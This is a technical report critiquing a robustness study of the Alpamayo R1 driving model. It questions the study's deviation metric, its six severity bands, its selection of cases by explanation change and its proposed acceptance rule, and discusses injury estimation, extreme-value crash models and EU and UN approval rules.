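The high-severity share is the fraction of explanation-change cases that fall in C4 or C5. Priyadershi and Frtunikj chose the term "high-severity" over "catastrophic" because they had no data on collisions, near misses or broken traffic rules. They treat the share as a stand-in for real severity.

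### What the metres measure

The deviation is a total over a plan's 64 waypoints, so a value in metres is not a distance on the road. The group means in *Lost in Fog* imply an average of about 16.3 metres at the strongest noise level (own calculation).

The total of 16.3 can't be a plain sum of the 64 distances between the clean and perturbed plans, because the average distance would then be only 0.25 metres. It must be at least 0.30 metres, since the perturbed plans are on average 0.30 metres further from the recording than the clean ones.

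The formula in *Lost in Fog* instead takes the square root of the summed squared gaps. Dividing the result by 8 (√64) gives the root-mean-square gap, an average that weights large gaps more heavily. For the strongest noise, this average is about 2.0 metres.

The last column of the table converts some of the published figures into the constant speed difference that would produce the same deviation if both plans followed the same straight road for 6.4 seconds (own calculation).

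| Published deviation | Root-mean-square gap (m) | Equivalent speed difference (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| 16.0 m (mean of C1) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 76.0 m (mean of C4) | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 124.2 m (mean of C5) | 15.5 | 15.0 |

*Lost in Fog* counts any deviation above 5 metres as unsafe and reports that 70.6% of plans exceed this threshold under the strongest noise. But a plan would reach the threshold just by being 0.6 km/h faster than the clean plan.

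If the whole difference is sideways, a gap that grows evenly along the path would end at about 1.1 metres. One that grows with the square of time, as it would under a constant difference in acceleration, would end at about 1.4 metres. Either gap could take a car over a lane marking, but not across the several lanes that *Lost in Fog* mentions. Some of the 70.6% certainly deviate much further, but the 5-metre count doesn't show how many.

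The conversion also shows that speed affects the score. A plan that is 2% too fast is off by 0.6 km/h at 30 km/h and by 2.4 km/h at 120 km/h, so the same relative error produces a deviation four times as large at the higher speed. Part of the difference between the mild and severe bands may therefore reflect how fast the car was going.

### Whether the bands are real

Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that the deviations fall into distinct groups rather than varying smoothly. If they do, the bands would correspond to different kinds of failure; otherwise, the bands are ranges on a continuous scale, and a tester could draw the boundaries elsewhere.

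A single exponential distribution reproduces much of the published data. An exponential with the same mean as the explanation-change cases, 21.8 metres, has a median of 15.1 metres, and *Lost in Fog* reports 15.4. The exponential also comes close to the six band averages. The table below divides one exponential distribution into six consecutive slices, with the same shares of cases as the bands, and gives the mean of each slice (own arithmetic).

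| Band | Published mean (m) | Mean of exponential slice (m) |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| C1 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| C2 | 29.4 | 30.9 |
| C3 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| C4 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| C5 | 124.2 | 122.0 |

A distribution with no groups would produce nearly the same table. The comparison is rough, because the published shares are rounded and bell curves overlap while slices do not. It also doesn't rule out real groups, since clumped data with the same overall shape would give similar means.

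Research on mixture models gives a reason to expect BIC to select too many bands. BIC has good theoretical support when the data really come from a mixture of the assumed shape, and *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) extends that support to a wider range of shapes. BIC is less reliable when the assumed shape is wrong. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) generated data from two skewed groups and fitted bell curves. BIC selected far more than two curves, because several symmetrical curves were needed to reproduce each skewed group.

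More data makes this worse. Bayesian mixture models assign a probability to each possible number of groups. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) prove that if the assumed shape of the groups is even slightly wrong, then under mild conditions the probability of any particular number falls to zero as the data grow. This happens because the model keeps adding groups to correct ever smaller errors in shape. In two gene-expression datasets, the estimated number of groups rose with sample size.

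The theorem doesn't cover BIC, but BIC can have the same problem. The benefit of correcting a fixed error in shape grows in proportion to N, while the penalty for an extra curve grows only with ln N. The bell shape must also be somewhat wrong for these data, because a bell curve always extends below zero and a deviation can't be negative.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj give several pieces of evidence for six bands. They repeated the fit from 20 random starting points, and six bands had the best BIC every time. This makes it unlikely that the software had settled on a poor solution, but all 20 runs used the same data, so they would also agree if the sixth curve were only correcting the shape.

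They also used five-fold cross-validation, which fits the mixture to four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest. In all five folds, six curves predicted the held-out data better than five did. This is good evidence that the sixth curve captures something repeatable, but that could be the skew of a smooth distribution rather than a separate group. The 5,443 pairs come from only about 1,470 clips, because 26.5% of clips never produced an explanation change. A stricter test would keep all the pairs from one clip in the same fold.

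According to the study, adding a sixth curve improved BIC twice as much as adding a seventh or eighth. Taken literally, this contradicts the choice of six, because any improvement from a seventh curve would make seven better than six. Presumably the figure compares the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction.

The study fitted each scenario class separately and selected between two and five bell curves for each. This doesn't establish its conclusion that no class has a single peak, because overlapping bell curves can add up to one peak. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) explains that an analyst may have to merge several fitted curves to recover one real group. It also reports that using mixtures of non-Gaussian shapes often gives a much better estimate of the number of groups.

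The study's last statistical argument uses the bimodality coefficient, a score based on skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) and excess kurtosis (how heavy its tails are compared with a bell curve). For large samples, the formula is

BC = (skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3)

Values above 5/9 (about 0.556) suggest more than one peak, and the deviations score 0.642. The study cites *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) for the cut-off, but that paper cautions that no measure of bimodality has clearly emerged as the standard. *The Affective Ising Model*, a paper on human emotions, warns that strong skew can raise the coefficient without a second peak. An exponential distribution, for example, has one peak, a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6, so it scores (4 + 1) / (6 + 3), which is exactly 5/9. Gamma distributions, a family that includes the exponential,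 never have more than one peak but can score up to 0.667 (own arithmetic). The score of 0.642 suggests that the deviations aren't exactly exponential, but it can't show whether the difference is a second peak or a different kind of skew, and it doesn't support dividing them into six groups.

A better check for separate peaks is the dip test, which gives the probability of seeing data this uneven if the true distribution had one peak. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* compared seven scores, and only the dip test came with such a probability. The dip test rejected a single peak for 8 of 22,283 genes, while 1,596 genes passed the recommended cut-off on another score.

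The most direct test would repeat the study's method on data that have no bands:

1. Fit one smooth, skewed distribution, such as a gamma distribution, to the 5,443 deviations.
2. Draw 5,443 random values from it, and repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Fit one to eight bell curves to each simulated set, using the study's settings, and record the number that BIC chooses.
4. Compare the results with the real data, including how much the sixth curve improves the fit.

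If BIC often selected six curves for the simulated sets, the six bands would be no evidence of separate kinds of failure. If it rarely selected more than four, the real data would have structure that the smooth distribution lacks. An analyst could also repeat the comparison with the integrated completed likelihood, a version of BIC that *Parsimonious Mixtures of Skewed Bilinear Factor Analyzers* describes. This version adds a penalty when the model can't clearly assign cases to groups, so it tends to favour fewer, better separated groups.

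Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the bands as a summary of this dataset. They do not claim that the model makes six kinds of internal decision, or that other driving models would show the same pattern.

Arbitrary bands can still be useful if their boundaries stay fixed. The study suggests that other testers fit a mixture to their own results and report the share in the top bands. If a new model's deviations were all exactly twice as large as Alpamayo R1's, a new fit would double the mean of every band and leave every share the same, so the worse model would get the same severity rating. A fixed boundary, such as a root-mean-square gap of 8 metres, would reveal the difference.

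### Selecting cases by explanation change

The bands leave out every case in which the explanation stayed the same, because the deviation averages 21.8 metres when the explanation changes and 4.1 metres when it doesn't, a ratio of 5.3. The ratio depends heavily on the perturbation. In *Lost in Fog*, it is 13.5 for light fog but 2.7 for the strongest noise, where the plan moves by 8.6 metres on average even when the wording of the explanation stays the same.

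Many large deviations never enter the severity analysis. The published rates imply that about 7,000 plans moved by more than 5 metres and that the explanation stayed the same for about 2,470 (35%) of them (own calculation). Explanation change would also be difficult to use as an alarm in a moving car, because the car has no clean image for comparison.

Part of the ratio may be a side effect of the test method. Alpamayo R1 uses random numbers to choose words, and it can also produce several different paths for the same scene. If words and paths draw on the same sequence of random numbers, changing the explanation's length changes which numbers are used for the path, so the path could change even if the explanation had no influence on it. Resetting the random seed before each run, as the studies did, doesn't prevent this. A tester could check for this effect by giving the path its own fixed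 sequence of random numbers.

The amount of rewording doesn't seem to affect the size of the deviation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured the word overlap between the two explanations in each changed pair and found almost no correlation with the deviation (r = −0.027). Complete rewrites and partial edits led to deviations of about the same size. *Lost in Fog* reports a much stronger correlation for the same measure, 0.45, but that figure includes the unchanged pairs, which have complete overlap by definition, so it mostly reflects the difference between changed and unchanged explanations.

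The two papers disagree about how meaningful the changes are. *Lost in Fog* says that 98.9% of them involve a different action word or object, and that harmless paraphrases are negligible. *When and How Severely* says that 71% keep the same type of action, and calls these surface rewrites. Both counts could be right, because the object can change while the action stays the same. If "slow down for the lead vehicle" becomes "slow down for the pedestrian", *Lost in Fog* would count a meaningful change and *When and How Severely* would count a rewording.

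Other figures are harder to reconcile. *Lost in Fog* sorts the changes under the strongest noise into three categories that add up to 83.4%. The remaining 16.6% would be about 175 cases, but the 98.9% figure allows only about 60 exceptions across all eight perturbations (own arithmetic). The categories may omit cases that changed in more than one way. *When and How Severely* bases its 71% on 5,310 changed pairs with a classified scenario, but elsewhere it counts only 4,156 such pairs.

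These definitions affect the severity figures, because the high-severity share is the number of severe cases divided by the number of cases in which the explanation changed. If 75 of 1,000 changed cases are severe, the share is 7.5%. If the model also reworded its explanation harmlessly in another 500 cases, the share would fall to 5% even though the driving had not improved.

Dividing the number of severe cases by all clips avoids this problem. The strongest noise changed 52.7% of explanations and brightening changed 31.9%, which puts the severe cases found so far at 4.0% of all clips under noise and 1.6% under brightening (own arithmetic). These severe cases are about 2.5 times as common under noise as under brightening, compared with 1.5 times among clips with changed explanations alone. The true figures could be higher, because these counts leave out severe deviations in clips whose explanation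 did not change.

### Why a deviation is not yet harm

Even a well-defined deviation shows only that the plan changed, and the change may be an improvement. If the perturbed plan is closer than the clean plan to what the driver did, the difference still counts as a failure in the score. Under the strongest noise, the two plans typically differed by about 2.0 metres, but the average error against the recording rose by only 0.30 metres. Much of the change therefore did not make the plans less accurate on average.

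Comparing plans with the recording fixes that problem but does not account for the surroundings. For example, stopping unnecessarily and failing to stop can produce equally large errors, although the danger is very different.

A car also replaces each 6.4-second plan long before it ends, so the errors of successive plans can add up or correct each other, depending partly on whether the perturbation persists. Dense fog affects every frame in much the same way, while random noise differs from frame to frame, so its effects may partly cancel out.

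Closed-loop tests, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj name as a natural next step, would show the outcome, including any collisions. The main obstacle is computing time. At Alpamayo R1's 8 to 15 seconds per frame, a 20-second scene with ten plans per second would take 27 to 50 minutes, and running all 1,996 clips under nine conditions would take roughly 8,000 to 15,000 hours on one processor (own arithmetic). The open-loop tests took 40 hours. Planning once per second would cut the closed-loop time to a tenth, and a tester could start with the clips that had the largest open-loop deviations.

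Simulated crashes also depend on how realistically the other vehicles behave. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated traffic at five signal-controlled junctions in Leeds, England. They used a model trained on real driving to simulate one hour of traffic five times for each junction, then scaled the crash counts up to a year. Police recorded between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes per junction per year. The simulation gave zero crashes per year at three junctions, 1,752 at the fourth and 47,304 at the fifth. The figure of 1,752 corresponds to one crash in five simulated hours (own arithmetic).

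Two simpler, rule-based traffic models produced no crashes, because their rules keep vehicles at safe distances. Liu and colleagues were simulating ordinary traffic, not testing an automated car, but a closed-loop test also needs simulated traffic, so its crash counts could be wrong for the same reasons.

### From impact speed to injury

When a simulation does produce a collision, the tester can estimate how badly it would hurt people. A common measure is delta-v, the change in speed that a vehicle undergoes in the impact. Wieberneit, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks*, calculate it for a rear-end collision in which the two vehicles move together afterwards. If vehicle 1 runs into vehicle 2 and v is the difference between their speeds, then

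Δv₁ = v × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

Δv₂ = v × m₁ / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses. The lighter vehicle always undergoes the larger change.

Injury-risk curves convert delta-v into a probability of injury. Wieberneit and colleagues use curves from NHTSA, with injuries graded from 1 (minor) to 5 (life-threatening). The risk of an injury of grade 3 or higher reaches 1% at a delta-v of 23.19 km/h in the striking vehicle and 30.86 km/h in the struck one.

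Suppose fog causes a driving model to miss a stationary vehicle, and the model's 2,000-kilogram car hits it from behind at 50 km/h. The outcome depends on what kind of vehicle the car hits (author's calculation).

| Struck vehicle | Δv of the car (km/h) | Δv of the struck vehicle (km/h) | Impact speed at which the first limit is reached (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 1,500 kg | 21.4 | 28.6 | 54 |
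| Lorry, 20,000 kg | 45.5 | 4.5 | 26 |

Both delta-v values stay below the 1% limits if the struck vehicle is a car, but if it is a lorry, the striking car's delta-v is nearly twice its limit, although the model made the same mistake at the same speed.

Ranking failures by delta-v can also reverse the order of the severity bands. Suppose a car is stopped behind another car, and a perturbed plan makes it drive forward at 15 km/h. The deviation is about 124 metres, the mean of the "emergency" band, C5. If the car hits the one in front at that speed, its own delta-v is only 6.4 km/h and the other car's is 8.6 km/h. Suppose instead that a plan on a country road stays 1 metre too far towards the oncoming lane. The deviation is 8 metres, which is closest to the mildest band, C0. But if this takes the car into an oncoming lorry at a combined speed of 100 km/h, the car's delta-v is about 91 km/h.

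A fuller estimate would also account for where the vehicles make contact and how likely each collision is. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as expected severity, weighting the severity of each possible collision by its probability. The method divides each vehicle into sections and gives every pairing of sections, such as front to side, its own severity function. It requires probability distributions for the other vehicle's position, heading and speed, and the result is only as accurate as those distributions. The paper's example measures severity by kinetic energy, so a tester would still have to relate that energy to injuries.

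Using an injury curve requires the masses and speeds at impact, which a recording without a collision can't provide. The two curves used here are for frontal and rear-end collisions between vehicles, so they don't give the risk to a pedestrian, for whom a much lower impact speed can be dangerous. A tester would need different data for a child crossing in front of a school bus.

### Estimating crashes from near misses

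Severe collisions may be too rare to appear in any practical number of runs. Extreme value models estimate their frequency from near misses, which are much more common. A typical measure of a near miss is time-to-collision, which is zero in a crash and otherwise the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speed and path.

In the version that Liu and colleagues used, the analyst keeps only the near misses below some limit u, such as 1 second, and fits a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to them. The curve has a scale s, which describes how widely the values spread beyond the limit, and a shape ξ, which describes how quickly the extreme values die out. The probability that one of these near misses is a crash is then

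P = (1 + ξ × u / s)^(−1/ξ)

Multiplying P by the number of near misses per hour gives the expected crashes per hour. If a model has 200 such near misses in 1,000 hours and P is 1%, it should crash about twice in that time.

The result is very sensitive to the shape. This table uses a limit of 1 second and a scale of 0.4 seconds (own arithmetic).

| Shape ξ | Probability that a near miss is a crash |
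|---|---|
| −0.20 | 3.1% |
| −0.30 | 1.0% |
| −0.35 | 0.26% |
| −0.40 | 0 |

With a shape of −0.40, the curve ends at zero seconds, so a crash is impossible under the model. At one of the Leeds junctions, the shape estimates from the five repeated simulations ranged from −0.53 to −0.29.

Liu and colleagues estimated annual crashes in two ways. All five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the police figures when they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, but only three did when they combined the five hours before fitting. For one junction that actually had one crash per year, the first method predicted 1.79 and the second 0.01.

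The confidence intervals were also wide, because the police data covered only three years. A guess of 1.5 crashes per year for every junction would have fallen within all five intervals too, although its average error would have been larger (0.83 crashes compared with 0.61, own arithmetic). The predictions are far better than the raw crash counts from the same simulations, but five junctions are too few to show that the method is reliable.

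The measure of a near miss has to suit the situation. In *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) find that time-to-collision works well when one car follows another but loses validity at junctions. Two vehicles on crossing paths may come very close without being on course to reach the same point at the same moment, and simple time-to-collision is then infinite. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by including each vehicle's length and width. Westhofen and colleagues advise using several measures together at urban junctions.

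Recordings from automated cars can supply near misses without a simulator. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) used motion data from Waymo cars at six locations in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They divided the data into 20-second blocks and kept the closest call between each pair of vehicles. Letting the risk vary with speed, acceleration and differences between sites improved a standard measure of fit by 6% to 11%. Testers would still need a simulator to study a driving model under perturbation, because they can't safely add fog to the camera images of a car in traffic.

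These models estimate how often crashes happen but not how severe they are. Liu and colleagues had too few crashes to separate severe ones from minor ones, and say doing so would require additional measures and a more complex model. One option is to model time-to-collision together with the change in velocity (delta-v) that a collision would have caused, but this requires data on even more near misses.

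The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme results of the same failures that cause near misses. This is plausible for a model that brakes slightly too late, because some of its stops will be closer than others. It is much less plausible for a model that fails to recognise a red light and drives through without braking. Such a model may have no near misses at signals before it first runs a red light, so its near-miss record would not help predict the crash.

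## Combining onset and severity into an acceptance rule

An acceptance rule turns test results into a decision about where a model may drive. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose a rule with two numbers for each scenario class: the onset threshold σ* and the high-severity share, the fraction of explanation changes that fall in bands C4 and C5. The threshold doesn't measure how bad the failures beyond it are, so the rule adds the share, which can't be used alone because it doesn't measure how often failures occur.

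### An entry for each scenario class

| Scenario class | σ* | Explanation changes | High-severity share | Study's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right | 30 | 22 | 13.6% | Tight, severe |
| Lane keeping | 50 | 450 | 2.9% | Match, mild |
| Following a vehicle | 50 | 1,501 | 3.0% | Match, mild |
| Passing | 70 | 512 | 3.3% | Loose, mild |
| Turning right | 70 | 88 | 6.8% | Loose, moderate |
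| Stopping at a signal | 70 | 602 | 11.8% | Loose, severe |
| Intersection | 70 | 981 | 8.8% | Loose, severe |

"Tight", "match" and "loose" compare each threshold with σ = 50, the limit that the study found for all scenarios together.

Signal stops tolerate more noise than lane keeping (70 against 50), but their high-severity share is about four times as large. Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute this to the kind of decision involved. A traffic light is a high-contrast object that stays visible through heavy noise, but if the model misjudges it, the plan switches between stopping and driving on, and the two paths quickly separate. Lane keeping depends on fainter cues, so it degrades earlier, but the path usually drifts only a little. Signal stops and passing both have a threshold of 70, so an operator who had only the thresholds would treat them alike, even though the high-severity share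 for passing is just 3.3%.

The evidence for this contrast is stronger on severity than on onset. The published percentages correspond to about 71 high-severity cases in 602 for signal stops and 13 in 450 for lane keeping. This gap is too large to be chance, even though several cases can come from one clip. The 95% intervals for the onset thresholds overlap, running from 50 to 70 for signal stops and from 10 to 70 for lane keeping, so lane keeping may tolerate as much noise as signal stops.

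The nudging figure is based on three high-severity cases out of 22, from at most seven clips. Even if the 22 cases were independent, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 35% (own calculation).

The study also doesn't report how many of the 71 signal-stop cases were plans to run a red light and how many were needless stops.

### The pass rule and its missing limit

Under the proposed rule, a scenario class s passes at noise level σ if

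σ ≤ σ*(s) and P(C4 or C5 | s) ≤ π*

where π* is the largest high-severity share that the developer will accept. Priyadershi and Frtunikj give no value for π* and say that deriving one from a target level of risk to society is out of scope.

They map the parts of the rule to five clauses of ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard.

| Clause | Subject | What the study supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Specification of the ODD | σ* for each class, with its confidence interval |
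| 6.4 | Severity | High-severity share |
| 6.5 | Acceptance of residual risk | σ* together with π* |
| 7.3 | Triggering conditions, which set off hazardous behaviour | The onset of failure at σ* |
| 12 | Release | The combined argument |

The entry for clause 6.5 stays incomplete until someone chooses π*. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW validated its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It finds that ISO 21448 offers little help with choosing π*, because the standard suggests breaking a risk limit for the whole vehicle down into requirements for its components but is vague about how to do so.

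The severity condition also doesn't depend on σ. If π* were 10%, signal stops would fail at every noise level, even zero, because their share is fixed at 11.8%. A developer couldn't make the class pass by restricting the model to clearer images, which is what an operating limit is usually for.

### A two-part model of failure

Statisticians have a standard way to combine how often something happens with how large it is when it does. A two-part model, or hurdle model, estimates the probability of a failure and then the distribution of severity among the failures. Each case has to cross the "hurdle" of failing before it has a severity. If s is the scenario class and x is the stress on the sensors, such as dense fog, then

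P(severe failure | s, x) = P(failure | s, x) × P(severe | failure, s, x)

Both factors depend on the scenario and the stress, and they use the same definition of failure. In a hypothetical example, a tester runs equal numbers of signal stops under strong noise and in dense fog.

| Stress | Plans that fail | Severe share of failures | Severe share of all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 50% | 4% | 2% |
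| Dense fog | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Both pooled | 30% | 10% | 3% |

Fog causes a fifth as many failures as noise but twice as many severe ones. The pooled row doesn't show this, so a developer who saw only that row might set a noise limit when a fog limit is more urgent.

The proposal by Priyadershi and Frtunikj resembles a hurdle model but differs from it in three ways. First, σ* marks where a class's average error crosses a limit, not the probability of failure, so a class with a loose threshold can still have a sizeable number of severe failures. For signal stops, the mean error may rise by up to 0.37 metres. If 3.5% of the plans each became 10 metres less accurate and the rest stayed the same, the mean would rise by 0.35 metres and the class would still pass (own arithmetic).

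Onset and severity also use different definitions of failure. Onset compares plans with the recorded drive, while severity compares the perturbed plan with the clean one and counts only cases in which the explanation changed. A plan can therefore move far from the clean plan without becoming less accurate. For right turns, the mean error fell under noise, which the study attributes to the small sample, yet about 6 of the 88 explanation changes were high-severity.

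Finally, σ* covers only noise, while the high-severity share pools all eight perturbations, four of which are fog or changes in brightness. In the study, fog raises the error most in signal stops and passing. Some of the 11.8% may therefore come from fog, which a noise threshold of 70 does not protect against. For lane keeping, the share includes cases at σ = 70, which the threshold of 50 already rules out.

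Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that a table for real deployment may need an entry for every combination of scenario and perturbation, but they have not published the severity counts for each combination.

### High-severity cases among all tests

The published counts let us apply the same correction as for noise and brightening, dividing the high-severity cases by all tests instead of by explanation changes. The table shows the results for each class, calculated for this report using eight tests per clip.

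| Scenario class | Tests | Explanation changed | High-severity cases | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right | 56 | 39% | 3 | 5.4% |
| Lane keeping | 1,704 | 26% | 13 | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 3,800 | 40% | 45 | 1.2% |
| Passing | 1,416 | 36% | 17 | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 320 | 28% | 6 | 1.9% |
| Stopping at a signal | 2,416 | 25% | 71 | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 2,752 | 36% | 86 | 3.1% |

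As before, these are minimum figures, because they leave out cases with an unchanged explanation.

High-severity cases are still about four times as common at signal stops as in lane keeping, but they are now slightly more common at intersections (3.1%) than at signal stops (2.9%). That difference could easily be due to chance, so the data don't support calling signal stops worse than intersections.

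The table also contradicts part of the study's account of its results. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say that failures at intersections and signals are rare but large. If a changed explanation counts as a failure, as it does in their severity analysis, the claim of rarity fits signals, where explanations changed in 25% of tests, the lowest rate of the seven classes. It doesn't fit intersections, where the rate was 36%, higher than in lane keeping.

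Which classes pass can depend on whether the limit π* applies to the high-severity share among explanation changes or among all tests. The study's table gives the share among explanation changes, but the formula for the pass rule doesn't include that restriction, so π* could apply to either. With a 5% limit on the share among explanation changes, only lane keeping, following and passing meet the severity condition. With a 5% limit on the share among all tests, every class meets it except nudging, which misses because of its three cases.

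### From severe plans to risk per hour

A severe plan in a test is still some way from an injury on the road. The missing steps are how often the car meets the scenario and how often a bad plan hurts someone. Werling and colleagues include both. For brief events, such as another car cutting in, they calculate

injuries per hour = λ × p_b × p_c × p_i

Here λ is how many times per hour the scenario occurs, and p_b is the probability that the car behaves dangerously in that scenario. p_c is the probability that this behaviour causes a collision, and p_i is the probability that the collision causes an injury of a given grade. The product p_b × p_c × p_i extends the hurdle model by one step, from failure to collision to injury.

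Their worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, concerns a broken-down car that partly blocks a motorway lane. The automated car meets this once every 50 hours, so λ is 0.02 per hour. If it does nothing, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal, which gives 0.002 deaths per hour. To meet a limit of one death per billion hours, the car can fail to react in at most one encounter in two million.

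Nobody could show such a low failure rate by testing the whole car. By the paper's estimate, that would take about two million encounters without a failure, and the rule of three would require six million for 95% confidence. Werling and colleagues instead use three separate detection channels (camera, lidar and radar) and brake when any two agree. In another of their examples, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. If their misses are independent, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000, and the tester needs about a hundredth of the data.

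That shortcut isn't available for Alpamayo R1 on its own, because the model plans from camera images with one network and fog can degrade every camera at once. To use the shortcut, a developer would have to add a separate system that doesn't depend on the cameras and then show that the two rarely fail together.

The same formula can supply the missing π*. Suppose that a developer allows signal stops to cause one death per 100 million hours. The following values are assumptions chosen for illustration:

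- the car stops at 20 signals per hour;
- at 1% of them, the images are as degraded as in the tests;
- 1% of high-severity plans lead to a collision;
- 1% of those collisions are fatal.

The car then meets 0.2 degraded signal stops per hour, and one high-severity plan in 10,000 leads to a death. At most 0.05% of plans at degraded signal stops may be high-severity to stay within the allowance. The measured rate is 2.9%, nearly 60 times higher. π* would be 0.2% if expressed as a share of explanation changes, as in the study's table.

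If only one signal stop in 10,000 had degraded images, the allowed rate would rise to 5% and the model would pass. A defensible π* therefore depends on how often a car meets the conditions and how much harm follows. Both differ among the seven classes, so no single value suits them all. The test set is also too small to demonstrate a rate below 0.05%, which would take about 6,000 independent tests without one high-severity plan. The study had 302 signal-stop clips.

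This estimate leaves out every failure on clear images, which account for 99% of signal stops in the example. The plan made from a clear image is the reference for severity, so it scores zero even if it runs a red light. A full estimate would have to treat clear images as one more condition and judge the plans made from them by what happens on the road.

Multiplying average probabilities can also understate the risk when one factor affects several of them. Suppose a car behaves dangerously in 1% of daytime encounters and 3% of night-time ones, and this always leads to a collision. Collisions cause injury 10% of the time by day and 30% by night, because traffic is faster at night. If day and night encounters are equally common, the injury rate is 0.5% per encounter, but multiplying the averages, 2% and 20%, gives 0.4%. Werling and colleagues advise cautious estimates or narrower scenarios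 in such cases.

They use a different formula for continuous driving, such as following a lorry. The share of driving time spent in the scenario replaces λ, and the number of dangerous failures per hour replaces p_b. The distinction matters for the seven Alpamayo classes because they include both countable events, such as signal stops, and driving that goes on for hours, such as lane keeping. A failure rate per 6.4-second plan doesn't convert directly into failures per hour because successive plans overlap and share the same conditions.

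### A model of hazards over a year of driving

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, simulate a car moving between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, fast or slow, and braking for a hazard or not. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states. In the model, accidents can happen only in the four braking states. Accidents at speeds above 15 metres per second (54 km/h) count as serious and the rest as minor.

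In one experiment, the car overlooks one hazard in 1,000 when it enters any braking state. After 9,100 hours, there is a 0.1% probability of a serious accident and a 0.12% probability of a minor one. Popov and colleagues then let perception fail in only one state at a time. The same failure rate causes more serious accidents between intersections than at them when the car is moving at high speed, but more at intersections when it is moving at low speed.

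Exposure probably explains much of the high-speed result. In the recordings, drivers went from fast driving to fast braking 2,870 times between intersections and only twice inside them. A scenario class with worse results per test, such as intersections for Alpamayo R1, may therefore add less to total risk if its most dangerous form is rare.

The absolute accident probabilities deserve less trust. Even one hazard per hour would mean about nine overlooked hazards in 9,100 hours, so the combined accident probability can be about 0.2% only if nearly all of them end harmlessly in the model (own arithmetic). Popov and colleagues say that the rate at which hazards turn into accidents may be impossible to measure accurately, and they vary it to see how much it affects the results.

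They also conclude that safety is far more sensitive to failures in planning than to failures in perception. The probability of a serious accident rises to 1.2% with a planning failure rate of 10⁻⁵. But the planning figure is a rate over time and the perception figure is a probability per hazard, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of failure is more dangerous.

### What current rules require

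EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets the manufacturer choose the acceptance criteria but requires the vehicles to be free of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. A footnote gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours. This limit covers all driving, and the allowance for signal stops in the example above would use a tenth of it.

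*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), non-binding guidance from the European Commission's research centre, stresses that the footnote is only an example. It points out that an aggregate target doesn't reflect particular uses, vehicles or operating domains, and suggests that manufacturers could derive a more specific one. A robotaxi company might use the record of human-driven taxis in the same area. The guidance also accepts expert judgement where detailed accident data don't exist.

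The regulation lists a minimum set of scenarios to test and requires manufacturers to generate others that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, but it doesn't set a maximum risk for each scenario. The Commission amended it in March 2026, and ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* describes the additions as safety requirements and validation procedures for cars that park themselves.

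The UN rules also don't set numerical limits for each scenario. Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, with the backing of the EU, the US, China, Japan and Britain, and that an official told AFP they should enter into force in January 2027.

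A session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes the March 2026 drafts as relying more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to release. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a note by the law firm Sidley on one of the drafts, likewise finds no single performance figure that every system must reach.

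Britain's own Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark and contains no numerical limit for each scenario either.

A manufacturer could include a two-part entry for each scenario class in its safety case under any of these regimes. The manufacturer would have to justify its choice of π*, and an approval authority would have to judge that justification without an official number to compare it with.

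### A limit on every class or on total risk

In BMW's framework, release depends on total risk. Werling and colleagues require a system to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers, by some safety factor, at each of three severity levels: light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal. They give each dangerous scenario a provisional share of the allowed total. If the car handles one scenario better than planned and another worse, engineers can move part of the first scenario's allowance to the second.

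A tree falling onto the motorway shows the advantage of this approach. In their illustrative figures, a tree lands between the automated car and the vehicle ahead about six times per billion hours. They assume that the car never reacts, always hits the tree, and causes a severe injury one time in ten. The resulting rate of 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours is low enough to accept without any countermeasure. A rule that capped the failure rate in every class would reject this car because it fails in every such encounter, and engineers would spend their time on a very rare danger.

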